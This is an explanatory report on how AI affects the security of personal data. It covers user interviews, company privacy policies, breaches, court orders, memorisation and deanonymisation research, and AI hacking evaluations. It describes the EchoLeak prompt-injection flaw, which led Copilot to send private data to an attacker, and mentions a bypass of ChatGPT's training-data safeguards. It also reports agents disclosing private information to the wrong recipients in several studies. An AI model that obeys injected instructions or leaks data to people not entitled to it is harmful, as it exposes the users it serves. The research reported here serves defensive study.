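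Other errors are about how the model works. *Beyond PII* (2025), a review of earlier research, discusses the interviews in Northeastern University's *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*. According to the review, some interviewees assumed that chatbots work like search engines and did not understand that a model can memorise parts of its training data. Someone who believes this may worry about who can see their search history, but has no reason to expect that the model could later reproduce their words.

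Wang's team asked 21 participants to go through the steps of booking a New York hotel with Gemini and with ChatGPT, using invented personal details, and then draw where they thought the data went. Four drew Gemini as an active go-between that collected their details and passed them to Google, and they did not extend their trust in Google to it. Four saw Gemini as little more than an interface to Google, and another four thought the two were the same thing. The other nine left Google out and drew the data going straight from Gemini to the hotel service. For ChatGPT, all 21 left out OpenAI, the company that runs it, and drew the chatbot dealing directly with the travel site Expedia.

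Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues suggest that the familiar Expedia logo made ChatGPT's workings seem easier to follow, while Google's services were hard to tell apart. Eight of the nine people who left Google out of their drawings were still concerned about Gemini, so forgetting about the parent company cannot be the main reason for the difference. Some participants may also have worried less about ChatGPT because it sent them to Expedia, a site they already knew, to enter their card details and finish the booking, whereas Gemini appeared to make the booking itself.

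Some misunderstandings increase worry. One participant in the mental health study thought that everything went into a big database from which the system constantly learned. Someone who believes this could expect a secret she types to turn up later in a stranger's chat, and two people in the April study wanted to know whether that kind of thing could happen. The risk is real but smaller than this belief suggests, because models memorise only some passages.

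News reports can mislead too. A woman in the April study stopped logging in to ChatGPT and asked it only generic questions after hearing that a "leak" had put people's chats on Google. Cao and colleagues call this a data breach, but the news article they cite is about public chats that search engines had indexed. She had good reason to dislike what she heard, but it wasn't evidence that anyone had broken into private conversations.

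Most of the mistaken beliefs found in these studies make people worry less, but that may be partly because of who took part. People whose mistaken beliefs had scared them away from chatbots would not have qualified for an interview. Researchers in this field also tend to look for misunderstandings that leave users exposed, since better design might correct them.

### Why some people are not worried

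Some people think they have nothing worth stealing. A man in the mental health study had told a chatbot he was self-conscious about his weight, but he said "my life is nothing special" and that anyone who got into his data would be disappointed. He worried more about his credit card. Another man felt better because the chatbot had none of his financial details. Kwesi and colleagues call this undervaluing of emotional disclosures "intangible vulnerability". What someone might do with a conversation about body image is much harder to picture than the loss from a stolen card number.

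Others judge a chatbot by the company that owns it. One of Wang's participants saw her card number as the riskiest thing she could give a chatbot, but she thought it would be safe with Google because it is a big company. Another user, a man who disliked Google's record on privacy, refused to give Gemini his payment details.

Eleven people in the mental health study took no steps to protect themselves, some for more than one reason. Five were resigned, including a man who said "I can't stop it anyway". One woman assumed that the company behind ChatGPT was probably selling whatever she shared about her mental health, because she believed this happens to all information. Five hoped their conversations would help improve AI for other people in distress. Seven accepted that harm was possible but cared more about getting relief now. About half of all the study's participants described professional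 help as too expensive or otherwise out of reach.

Only some of these people are unworried. The woman who thinks companies sell everything expects harm but has stopped trying to prevent it. People can also be very worried and still use AI. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports on 18 people who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. All of them gave ease and convenience as a reason. One, a Californian who rated their privacy concern 9 out of 10, had asked about symptoms of perimenopause.

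### What would reassure them

In the April study, the most common request was for companies to disclose who can access users' data, made by nine of the 21 interviewees. Five wanted to know what the tools store, train on or infer about them. But companies' own disclosures may not be enough, since eight doubted the information already available. Four wanted independent audits, and one man suggested combining government and private certification, as with organic food.

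One man in the October study said he would have far more confidence in temporary chats if an outside body had confirmed that the company deletes them. Others asked for passwords on sensitive conversations or for automatic deletion. In the mental health interviews, nine people wanted chatbots to recognise when a conversation turned to mental health and then offer a privacy warning or a temporary chat.

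It is uncertain how much these features would reduce worry. Participants were describing what they would like, and only experiments can show how people respond to a real notice. One man proposed a warning every time the app opens, like the label on a cigarette packet. That might well increase worry. By contrast, a woman who skimmed some privacy policies felt "a little bit better" even though she got bored and did not understand everything in them.

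### Britain, Italy and people who do not use chatbots

Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) found similar misunderstandings in the UK. For *Hoovered up as a data point*, they surveyed 211 regular users and asked open-ended questions about the difficulty of protecting their privacy. Many thought that deleting their data or opting out of training would make a model forget what it had already learned. Only 7% had opted out. In their open-ended answers, people said they were cynical about privacy and found the technology too complicated to deal with.

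In *"AI is from the devil." Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing*, Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025) surveyed 422 people, including non-users, and let them explain in writing why they did or did not use chatbots. A large majority of the non-users said they had no need or opportunity. Privacy was more prominent in the answers of people who already used chatbots. Half of these users said they would be willing to stop over privacy, for example after a leak, but they were answering about a hypothetical event. In the April interviews, only three of the 21 participants had cut back or stopped.

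*Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) divides 373 non-users in Italy into 222 who had chosen not to use chatbots or saw no use for them, and 151 who did not know about them or could not use them. Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability. They might not start without such guarantees, but the guarantees would not give people who have no use for a chatbot a reason to start, or teach anyone how to use one.

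## Company policies and incident reports on what AI services collect and leak

The interviewees' main fears were about the company behind the chatbot. Companies' policies are good evidence of whether these fears are justified, because a company has little reason to claim rights it does not want over people's data. Policies are weaker evidence that a company limits what it does with people's information, since outsiders can rarely check whether it deletes data as promised.

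### Default training and the limits of opting out

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford examined the policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default and that some keep the chats indefinitely. To work this out, they had to read help pages and other linked documents as well as the main policies, which few users would do.

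The companies have since revised their terms, but OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) still allow training on consumer chats unless the user changes a setting. So does Anthropic's policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. ConductAtlas (2026) reads Meta's policy as allowing the company to train on public posts and on people's exchanges with its AI.

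| Company and date of policy | Training on consumer chats | What users can do | How long chats last | Who may read them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 24 August 2026 (Europe) | Yes, by default | Turn off a setting or use temporary chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Staff and contractors, for four listed reasons |
| Google, 13 October 2026 | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | Turn off "Keep activity" or use temporary chats | 18 months by default; up to three years for reviewed chats | Reviewers, who see a subset |
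| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Turn off a setting or use incognito chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training systems | Few staff, mainly for training, feedback and safety |
| Meta, 23 July 2026 | Yes | Adjust ads and feeds, which changes what users see | No fixed period for most data | Staff, in "some cases" |

Anthropic changed its default most recently. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using its chatbot, Claude. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, but the second matters more for people who click past a pop-up without reading it.

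Opting out also covers less than people might expect. Anthropic still uses conversations flagged by its safety software to improve its detection of harmful content. Google's reviewers may still read chats to protect "Google, our users and the public" when the activity setting is off, and a user who sends feedback also shares up to 24 hours of recent chats. At OpenAI, opting out stops staff and contractors from reading chats to improve its models, but they may still read them to investigate abuse, answer a support request or handle a legal matter.

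Deleting a chat may not remove every copy either. If the bus driver had asked Gemini about his blood-pressure tablets and a reviewer had read the chat, he could delete it, but Google would keep the reviewed copy for up to three years because it had already separated that copy from his account. OpenAI may also keep deleted chats that it has stripped of identifying details for training. Removing the account name helps, but a message could still identify the driver if it mentioned his depot, doctor and shift. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they try to filter personal details out of training data.

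The longest retention periods apply to chats that break the rules or appear to. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety software gave them for up to seven. According to the same page, deleting a chat does not remove it from models already trained on it.

Few people make formal requests about their data. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide for 2024, when ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI completed 739,248 of them at least in part.

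Employers get better privacy terms than consumers. OpenAI does not train on chats from its business, education and healthcare workspaces by default, and Anthropic excluded its commercial services from the 2025 change. Google (2026) publishes separate privacy terms for business, education and public-sector customers. These terms limit how the AI company uses workers' data, but they don't stop employers from seeing it. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the administrators of a business account may read what employees type, so the three interviewees who were unsure whether their employers monitored them had good reason to be.

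### Selling data and selling ads

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they do not sell users' data, but a company can make money from a conversation without selling it. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's exchanges with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see. More than a billion people a month were using Meta AI at the time. Meta counts features on its Ray-Ban smart glasses among its AI products, as well as the chatbot in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads*.

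OpenAI shows ads to people on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, and it can use their past chats to choose the ads. In Europe it asks for consent first. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, and do not see the conversations. Google says it does not use Gemini chats for ads and would tell users if that changed. Claude has no ads, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

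The interviewee who assumed that ChatGPT's owner was selling what she said about her mental health was therefore probably wrong. But if she uses the free version with personalised ads switched on, what she types can affect the ads she sees, and she may not care much about the difference between that and selling her data.

### Memory, email and agents

Early chatbots kept each conversation separate, so a stranger who saw one chat learned only what was in it. With memory switched on, Gemini uses past chats to build a profile of the user, which Google warns may include sensitive information. Users can read and edit a summary of what it remembers. Anyone who stole that summary would quickly learn things that might otherwise take hours of reading to find.

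Connected apps can give a chatbot information that the user never typed into it. Gemini can draw on emails, files, photos, contacts and call logs, depending on what the user connects. As an AI agent, it can also use a browser on Google's servers to carry out tasks on websites where the user is logged in. This involves storing cookies, the small files that keep a person signed in. Someone who stole them might be able to enter the accounts without a password.

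The products are changing quickly. The May version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) already covered the remote browser. By October, Google had added a Mac app that can edit files in folders the user connects, and a feature that makes phone calls for the user. It had also added a warning that Gemini might make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly". Google also warns that tools users connect from other companies may expose passwords and accounts, and that it does not monitor or secure these tools.

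Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, Claude may likewise send a user's messages to a connected service, and what it retrieves there becomes part of the user's data at Anthropic. Some connections stay open until the user turns them off, so a person who links an email account for one task in March may still be giving access in December.

Google also makes users choose between privacy and some of Gemini's features. If a user turns off "Keep activity" to stop Google from training on her chats, Gemini can no longer carry out tasks in the remote browser or search her Google email and documents.

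AI companies also collect information about people who have never used a chatbot. If a ChatGPT user connects their phone contacts, OpenAI uploads the address book, including the details of people who do not use its services. Naidu (2025) points out in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook also records what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. Many Americans who do not use chatbots expect AI to make their information less secure, and this kind of collection is one way that could happen.

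### Ordinary mistakes with unusually private data

Most known leaks from AI services began with errors that could happen at any website. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023) attributes this to a bug in an open-source program that the site used to fetch stored data quickly. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the program could send that user's data to someone else. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during one nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and contacted the affected subscribers.

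In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open on the internet with no password. *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database* (2025) describes more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for the company's systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Wiz did not say how many people's chats the database contained, and its researchers could not know whether anyone else had found it first.

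A similar mistake exposed far more people who used Chat & Ask AI, a phone app from a much less famous company, Codeway, that gives access to models made by larger companies. In early 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that Codeway had set up the app's database wrongly. A security researcher said he could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, by his count, including some who had asked about suicide. Codeway fixed the setting after he reported it, and the report contains no sign that criminals copied the messages. Comparing the big companies' policies doesn't fully show the risk, because a person who uses a well-known model through another company's app depends on the security of both companies.

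Data can also leak through an AI company's suppliers. In November 2025 an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse visits to its website for software developers. The stolen file contained some developers' names, email addresses, rough locations and browser details. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the file contained no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to watch for phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords), but it did not publish how many people were affected.

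In the summer of 2025, people's chats appeared in Google searches without any break-in. ChatGPT let users create a public link to a conversation and tick a box to let search engines find it. Fast Company found about 4,500 such chats in Google's results, some of them very personal, and OpenAI then removed the option and worked to have the pages taken down. This exposure frightened the interviewee who had stopped logging in to ChatGPT. That August, Forbes reported a larger case involving more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's users had pressed a "share" button, but many probably meant to send a link to one friend.

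In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security described a failure that, unlike these, depended on how a language model works. EchoLeak was a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. If an employee asked Copilot a question that led it to read an attacker's email, the assistant could send private information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

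The record therefore supports worries about stored conversations better than the idea that thieves have been extracting people's secrets from the models themselves, for which it contains little evidence. AI can make personal information less secure without any new method of attack, because people tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages in far more detail than they would type into a search engine, and companies store what they say. Wrongly configured databases have been common for many years, but exposing one full of these conversations does more damage than exposing one full of shopping orders.

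### Court orders and fines

In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times was suing the company over its use of newspaper articles and wanted to search users' chats for evidence. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and many businesses that build on OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses whose contracts already barred OpenAI from storing their data.

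For several months, a court order in a newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI required the company to keep chats even if users deleted them. OpenAI no longer had to keep new conversations after 26 September 2025. In October, it said that it still held some data from April to September, and that only a small legal and security team could see it. OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit and calls the newspaper's demand an overreach, but the basic facts of the order are not in dispute.

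In November 2025 a magistrate judge went beyond preservation and ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The users had no part in the lawsuit. The Duke interviewee had feared for a law firm's strategy. This order was narrower, because the lawyers wanted evidence about the newspapers' articles and the judges limited who could see the chats, but it confirms that a court can make a company hand over conversations that people believe are private.

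Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, days after the bug that exposed chat titles. It allowed the service back about a month later, after OpenAI had made changes. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a proper legal basis, had failed to notify the regulator of the March 2023 breach and had not checked users' ages. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. According to press reports, a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

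OpenAI had already described what happened in March 2023 itself, and the annulment of the penalty does not change those events. But it makes the case a poor example of regulators holding AI companies to account, which most of Pew's respondents already doubted the US government could do.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

AI can also put people's data at risk at companies that have no connection to chatbots, by helping attackers find flaws in ordinary software. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, including many that hold customers' names, addresses and passwords. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using models from OpenAI and Google, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026).

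The researchers had told PHP's developers about the flaws privately, which normally gives developers time to prepare a fix before criminals find out. This time word leaked early, so website owners had to install the fixes while attackers, perhaps with AI of their own, tried to work out how to use the flaws. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

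*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reported on 26 October that attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left unprotected, but that there were no reports of the mass exploitation many had feared. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, and owners who were slow to update would have stayed exposed for longer.

People could reasonably draw opposite lessons from this. AI found two serious flaws that human programmers had missed, and the software is safer now that they are fixed. But it would have been dangerous if criminals had used AI to find the flaws first, and millions of website owners unexpectedly had to install the fixes before attackers could exploit them. Whether AI makes data less secure overall depends partly on who finds such flaws first and how quickly everyone else installs the fixes.

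### Have breaches increased because of AI?

If AI were already making personal data much less secure, one might expect data breaches to increase. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a nonprofit that has tracked US breaches since 2005, counted about 1,800 in 2022, 3,200 in 2023, 3,150 in 2024 and 3,300 in 2025. The total rose by more than three-quarters in the year after ChatGPT's release, which looks like strong evidence that AI has made personal data less secure.

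A large number of the 2023 breaches seem to have had little to do with AI. They came from one criminal group's attack on MOVEit, a program that organisations use to transfer files. The attackers used a type of flaw that programmers had known about for more than 20 years. Between 2023 and 2025, the annual total of breaches rose by only about 4%, even though AI models improved enormously and their use spread. AI may have helped attackers and defenders about equally, or its effect may have been too small to see among the other causes.

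The British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* also shows no steady rise. In it, 43% of businesses said they had experienced a breach or attack in the previous year, down from 50% in the 2024 survey. The survey counts attempts, such as phishing emails, as well as successful thefts, and businesses can report only what they notice.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* examined breaches at 600 organisations and found that attackers had used AI in 16% of them, often to write phishing messages or impersonate people. That figure may be unreliable, because IBM sells security products and victims often have to guess what tools an attacker used. Even if it is right, AI did not necessarily cause those breaches, since a criminal who used a chatbot to write a convincing email might have written a good enough one without it.

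The number of recorded AI incidents has grown much faster than breach totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. A separate OECD monitor, which uses software to gather incidents from the news, recorded a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026.

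These lists cover all kinds of harm, so a rise of 55% in a year could come entirely from deepfakes, with no change in data leaks. They also depend on what journalists choose to report. Entries in the AI Incident Database are more reliable because human editors check them, but this process favours prominent cases and English-language news. The OECD's software covers more languages, but its count can rise just because newspapers are writing more about AI.

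Both lists miss leaks that nobody discovers or admits to. The public knows about DeepSeek's open database only because a security firm went looking and published what it found. The lists also have no baseline. AI use grew so much between 2022 and 2025 that incidents could multiply while the risk to each user fell, and nobody can observe how many breaches there would have been in those years without AI. A better test would need breach notices that include how the attacker got in and whether AI played a part, but most American notices now omit the cause of the breach.

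### What had happened by the time Pew asked

By the time of Pew's February 2026 survey, the news had covered the ChatGPT bug, DeepSeek's database, the searchable chats, the Mixpanel theft, the Chat & Ask AI leak and the court orders in the New York Times case. Meta had been using AI chats to target ads for two months, and OpenAI had begun testing ads in ChatGPT about a week before. The PHP emergency happened eight months after the survey, and the latest versions of the companies' policies also came later, so neither could have influenced the answers.

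Pew's other results suggest that this run of bad news does not fully explain the 71%, though Pew did not ask people what they had heard. Almost all of these events happened between its surveys of August 2024 and February 2026, yet Americans' confidence in AI companies did not fall between those surveys, and the worldwide trust that Ipsos measures barely changed. Many people may have missed these stories. Others, like the interviewees who assumed that companies already sold or lost whatever they collected, may have heard them without changing their minds.

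## Laboratory tests of what AI models can reveal, infer and break into

Incident records cover only harm that somebody noticed and reported. Researchers can also attack AI models under controlled conditions and count how often they succeed, which can reveal a danger before criminals exploit it. But an ordinary person's chance of being harmed also depends on how many people try the attack, whom they target and what defences they meet, so a laboratory success rate does not measure that chance.

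### Memorised text

During training, a language model can usually predict the next word from general patterns. For example, "patience" is a good guess after "thank you for your", even in a text the model has never seen. But nothing in a plumber's name predicts his phone number, so the model can get better at predicting the digits only by storing them in some form. If his advert appears on hundreds of websites, the model has hundreds of chances to store them.

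*The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes that developers train AI models on text from across the internet, which includes people's addresses, and that models adapted for medicine may learn from patient records. Some companies also train models on users' chats.

Researchers call it *extraction* when they get a model to output text from its training data. One test is to supply the beginning of a known training document and check whether the model continues it word for word. In a harder test in 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had a model write a lot of text, then used statistical signs to pick out the passages it had probably memorised. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they recovered hundreds of exact passages, some rare and sensitive.

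Carlini and colleagues later found that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the amount of preceding text the researcher supplies. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from various models. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) recounts that they also found a way around the safety training that normally stops ChatGPT from reciting its training data.

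More recent attacks work better, at least on older models. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports exact extraction rates of up to 22.2% for Llama 2 and 16.0% for Llama 1, two Meta models that were already more than two years old. The attackers needed no knowledge of the training data. These rates measure how often the attack worked, not how much of the training data was extracted, and they can't be applied to the chatbots people use today. Other researchers have reconstructed certain copyrighted books almost completely from models that anyone can download.

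A bestseller is much easier to extract from a model than a private message, because copies and quotations of it appear all over the internet. The bus driver's question about his blood-pressure tablets would probably appear in the training data once, if at all. Two of the Duke interviewees wanted to know whether what they typed could turn up in a stranger's chat. These results suggest that it could, but probably not if they typed it only once.

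Some tests also exaggerate the danger. If the researcher's question already contains the passage, the model may just copy it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) shows that capable models given such a test reproduce text they never trained on at essentially the same rate as text they did train on. Researchers can check for this by running every test on both kinds of text and comparing the rates. Unpredictable strings are better evidence of memorisation than ordinary sentences. A model that had never seen the plumber's number would have about one chance in ten million of guessing seven random digits, so if it gets them right without help, it has almost certainly memorised them.

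### Guesses from ordinary writing

A model can also infer things about a person that appear nowhere in its training data. Suppose a man writes on a forum that his gritting shift clashed with his daughter's prelims. British councils send out gritters to treat icy roads, and "prelims" are practice exams in Scottish schools. He is probably a council worker in Scotland with a teenage child, though he never says so, and this narrows down his age and income too. The model can infer this because it has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to go with which places, jobs and ages.

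In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy. A skilled investigator could spot the same clues, but would need to be paid for hours of work. In 2025 Du and colleagues reported accuracy of 85% to 92% for a system that extracts personal details from pseudonymous posts.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI could identify the people behind such accounts. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing the links, names and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a description of each person and let it search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and it gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt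 cost between $1 and $4.

The agent claimed 251 matches and got 226 right, so its *precision*, the share of claimed matches that are correct, was 90%. It could have found 338 people, so its *recall*, the share of those people it did find, was 67%.

An agent with 90% precision still makes many errors. Suppose a company uses such an agent to identify its online critics, and the agent claims 1,000 matches. About 100 will be wrong, and the company will not know which, so it could blame about 100 people for what strangers wrote. At the rates in the Hacker News test, the agent would need to investigate about 1,350 accounts to produce those 1,000 names, at a cost of roughly $1,350 to $5,400.

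Everyone in that test had a LinkedIn profile to find. Precision falls when many people don't have one. For example, a method might name 60% of findable people correctly and 5% of them wrongly, and also give a wrong name for 5% of people who can't be found. If 1,000 accounts all belong to findable people, it makes 650 claims, of which 600 are right, a precision of 92%. If only 100 of those accounts belong to findable people, it makes 60 correct claims and 50 wrong ones, a precision of 55%. An attacker can compensate by making a claim only when the evidence is very strong, but will then find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one of their methods could keep its precision at 90% even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, and still find about 9% of findable people.

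They also searched in the other direction, starting from the LinkedIn profiles of 987 people who all had Hacker News accounts and looking for those accounts among about 89,000 on the site. At 99% precision, their method found 45.1% of them, while an older method that compares listed facts such as cities and employers found 0.1%. In a third test, they took people who discuss films on Reddit, split each person's posts into two artificial accounts, and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched only 3.1% of people who had mentioned a single film in both accounts but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, so details that may be harmless alone can identify a person when combined.

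The researchers acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for the general public. People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn profile may never have tried to be anonymous, and someone hiding from a violent ex-husband would write more carefully. They also cite a study in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. But they used models such as GPT-5.2 that are no longer the strongest, and stronger models might identify more people in the same tests.

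In one test, Lermen and colleagues used 125 interviews in which an AI asked scientists about their work. Anthropic had published the interviews after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to name 33 of the scientists, who had talked about past research. The researchers checked its matches by hand and judged that nine were right and two were wrong, but they could not be certain. Scientists are easier to trace than most chatbot users because they publish papers under their own names. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that removing names makes a conversation anonymous, which matters for the deleted chats that OpenAI may keep and for the 20 million chats that a court ordered it to give the newspapers' lawyers.

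### Agents that share private data with the wrong people

Even without an attacker, an AI agent that can read someone's email and files can expose private data while helping with a task. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which people may think is appropriate to share with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer. A filter that looks for medical terms can't tell the two cases apart, because only the recipient differs.

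*CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on workplace tasks of this kind. Each scenario normally contained four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that the agent should have withheld. The rate of privacy violations ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, and the rate at which agents leaked sensitive items reached 26.7%. Agents that passed on more necessary information also tended to leak more (correlation 0.40), so a company can't fix the problem just by making its agent share more or less.

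The researchers gave the agent private information in every test, whereas many real tasks involve none, so these rates don't mean that half of the emails an agent writes will reveal a secret. Another model, GPT-5.2, wrote the scenarios and marked the results, and its mistakes could have affected the scores. The agents also ran on models that are now old.

Newer models still make such mistakes, though it is harder to say how often. In one example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), a test had a human resources employee ask an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a job candidate an update, using information from Gmail and Google Docs. The agent disclosed private information that did not belong in the message. This matches Google's warning that Gemini might share users' data with third parties unexpectedly.

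An agent shared by several people may also pass one person's information to another. A manager might tell an office's AI assistant about an employee's illness, and the assistant might later mention it to a colleague who asks about the holiday rota. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, found that even the most advanced models they tested did not reliably keep information to the users allowed to see it. Better system design helped, but the models' poor judgement about what to share limited the improvement. In *Got a Secret?* (2026), agents became more likely to disclose sensitive details after seeing other agents do so.

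### Breaking into a simulated company

Most people's data is stored on the networks of companies and public bodies that they have to trust, such as employers, shops and hospitals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, builds imitations of such networks to test whether AI models can break into them.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest test network so far. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has strong security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Both models gained the control they were told to seek in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, the best result had been on a small, weakly defended network, which Claude Mythos Preview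 fully compromised in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's report at the time.

GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. This does not prove that the model would always succeed, since a model with a 78% success rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 12 runs in a row. But even 78% would be a high success rate for an attack on a well-protected network, and the typical run was cheap. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

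Several of the test's conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the safeguards meant to stop them from helping with hacking, so the result does not show what the public could do with the models. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or defensive AI responded to the intrusion. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest security updates, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

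Other differences from a real company could have made Zero Energy easier or harder to attack. It was small and ran entirely on its own machines, while most organisations also use cloud services. But it had no employees who might fall for a fake email and no forgotten old computers, either of which can give an attacker an easy way in. AISI also thinks a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

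The test therefore shows that the models can defeat serious defences when nobody is watching, but not how often criminals will do so or how many people's records they will steal. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

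Two months later, however, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were using cheap, freely available models or illegally resold access to others, so safeguards on the best-known chatbots offer limited protection. Because the weaknesses they exploited were not new, organisations that install updates promptly and protect their passwords can still keep many of these attackers out. Those that neglect these basics have less time to fix problems. The NCSC was describing attacks on organisations and did not estimate how likely any one person's data is to leak.

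### Using AI to find and repair flaws

AI could also make personal data more secure, as 3% of Pew's respondents expected. Developers can have a model check their software for flaws before release, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. If developers find most of the serious flaws first, attackers will have fewer left to exploit, however good the attackers' AI is.

Defenders are finding more flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April so they could secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said advanced models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, maker of the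 Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers.

It is less clear that the new model was the reason. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and organisations that search much harder will find more flaws, even with tools they already had. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main improvement may have been fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. That still saves time for the people who check each report.

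The evidence of progress is stronger for attack. After finding a flaw, an intruder must work out how to exploit it. On tests that mostly measure this skill, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Defenders also benefit from this skill, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real, but it leaves them less time to repair a flaw once attackers know about it.

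Developers are fixing more flaws as more are discovered. In November 2026, the head of the NCSC said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a published fix protects nobody until someone installs it, as the PHP emergency showed. A large bank may do so within hours, while a dentist with an old booking system may take months.

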